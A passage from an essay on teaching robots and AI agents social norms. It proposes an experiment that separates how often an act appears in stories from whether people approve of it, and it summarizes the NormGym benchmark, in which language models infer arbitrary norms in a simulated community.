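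Another reply is that a robot on a narrow errand only needs to conform. Someone waiting for medicine doesn't care whether the robot can justify property rights. Parents, too, start by rewarding behaviour they consider right, long before a child can follow the reasons. Kim and colleagues accept that this approach has practical advantages for machines too, but say it "does not add up to genuine ethical reasoning".

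Conformity is enough if the usual way of doing the errand is acceptable, the real town resembles the simulated one, and nothing morally important happens that the stories leave out. A designer can check how people usually run the errand and can test the robot in the real town, but nobody can guarantee that nothing unexpected will happen. If one trip in 10,000 involved something like a customer collapsing, a single household robot might never encounter it, but a fleet making a million trips a day would do so about 100 times daily. So the reply is convincing for a small number of supervised robots, but much less convincing for a widely used product.

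### A test that varies frequency and approval separately

The 2016 experiments can't show whether stories convey approval, because every act they included was either common in the stories and approved of, or absent from them and disapproved of. A better experiment would also include acts that are common but disapproved of and acts that are absent but approved of.

The experiment could use an arbitrary act, so that people's existing opinions have little effect. Suppose customers in an invented town sometimes ring a bell at the back of the pharmacy before they leave. In some versions of the town, residents like the bell as a way to thank the staff, and in others they dislike it because it disturbs them. Experimenters would tell each storyteller about one version, including how many customers ring the bell and how many residents approve, and then ask for an account of an ordinary trip to the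 pharmacy. With four towns and 60 storytellers for each, the 240 stories would cost $144 to $240 at the rates Li paid.

The plot graph would allow plots with and without the bell. With a base value of 10 and γ at 1, ringing the bell earns a reward of 10 multiplied by the share of stories that mention it, and each unrewarded step on the way subtracts 1. Researchers can therefore measure how much the agent has learned to value the bell by moving the bell further away in new training runs until the agent stops ringing it. The last three columns give the predicted detour, in unrewarded steps, at which the agent no longer gains anything by ringing the bell.

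| Town | Customers who ring | Residents who approve | If stories record frequency | If stories record approval | If stories mix both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 20% | 80% | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 20% | 20% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The results from towns B and C would settle the question. If tellers leave out what they disapprove of, as Riedl believes, few will mention the bell in town B, even though most customers ring it. The experimenters could check this from the stories alone, before training any agent. With 60 stories per town, the margin of error on each share would be about 10 to 13 percentage points, small enough to tell 80%, 50% and 20% apart.

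I suspect the results would fall between the frequency and mixture columns, because the instructions are to describe a typical trip. If the results matched the approval column, that would be strong evidence for Riedl's account of tellers. It still wouldn't show that the agent had learned a value, since the stories would give the agent only a number and no information about why the bell mattered.

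A second stage would test whether the agent has learned more than a habit. After training, the experimenters would move the bell to another corner and see whether the agent looks for it, which would suggest a preference. Then they would send the agent to a grocer's that has a similar bell, without giving it new stories, to see whether it has learned a rule. Quixote's agent should fail both tests, because its table has no useful estimates for either place.

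Tellers who have just read a description of the town may simply copy it. A follow-up could avoid this by using a real behaviour where what people do differs from what they approve of, such as speeding. The strictest version would replace the bell with theft, in a town where most customers steal and most residents condemn it. If tellers from that town still described paying, their stories would have left out a common wrong, and the agent would learn to be more honest than most customers.

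### How current language models learn norms from others

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents learn a community's norms by living in it. The community is simulated on a grid, with six to ten agents at a time in one of ten places, such as a café, a bank or a pharmacy. A newcomer has to complete two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and work out a hidden norm that it is physically able to break. Whenever any agent breaks the norm, a red X visible to everyone appears over that agent for one step.

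The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a language model can't have learned them from its training data. Each one governs where agents may go, how or when they may move, what shape a queue must have, or who gets which seat or door. For example, one allows movement only on even-numbered turns, and another forbids leaving by the left door.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and writes down what it thinks the norm is. For each norm, it must then act on its final belief in new situations, three in the café and three in another place. As in the pharmacy errand, the shortest route to the goal always breaks the norm. A run counts as a joint success if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

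| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best Q-learning agent | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88% | 88% |

The human figure comes from 50 people who played 25 of the norms. It uses only the best performance on each norm, so it shows that the tasks are possible but is weak evidence of how well the average person does. Four smaller language models succeeded at most 4% of the time.

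The Q-learning agents, which used neural networks instead of a table, trained on each norm for a million steps but still lost most of their success in a new place, as one would expect from a habit. The stronger language models lost much less. Once a model had found a norm, it could usually follow it in a new place, which is closer to having a rule. GPT-5.6 Sol followed norms well when told what they were, and its main difficulty was discovering them.

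The models' beliefs improved most after they received a red X themselves, less after they saw another agent receive one, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it had to keep its distance from agents of other groups. It saw 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted this belief, but gave up the belief only after it was penalized itself. Quixote has the opposite weakness, because it learns only from accounts of what people do and never from anyone's disapproval.

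One further experiment comes close to separating frequency from approval. Li, Zhang and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had been perfect and gave all the other agents an extra, unrelated behaviour, such as always pausing after each move. Leaving it out carried no penalty. The model stayed perfect on six of the eight norms and never mistook the extra behaviour for the norm. Its performance fell on the other two, and in one it interpreted the pauses as a sign of rules about queuing and right of way. A method that weighted behaviour by frequency would have given the pauses full weight, because all the other agents paused.

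The experiment has no case like town B, where most people do something that the community condemns. During the learning phase, only one other agent ignored the norm at a time, so violations were always unusual as well as punished. The sample is also small, with eight norms and one model.

A higher score wouldn't show that a model had acquired values. A newcomer loses 20 points for breaking the norm and earns 10 for each goal, so even a purely selfish one has good reason to comply. Because the norms are arbitrary, a newcomer can learn at most what this community punishes.

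Li, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 33 of the norms, which helped only a little. On the other 17, its joint success rose from zero to 13.7% under the best of four training methods, and it still hardly changed its beliefs after watching others. The researchers acknowledge that their community is simpler than a real one because its norms are fixed and its penalties are immediate and public, whereas a customer who pushes to the front in a real pharmacy may get only a look.
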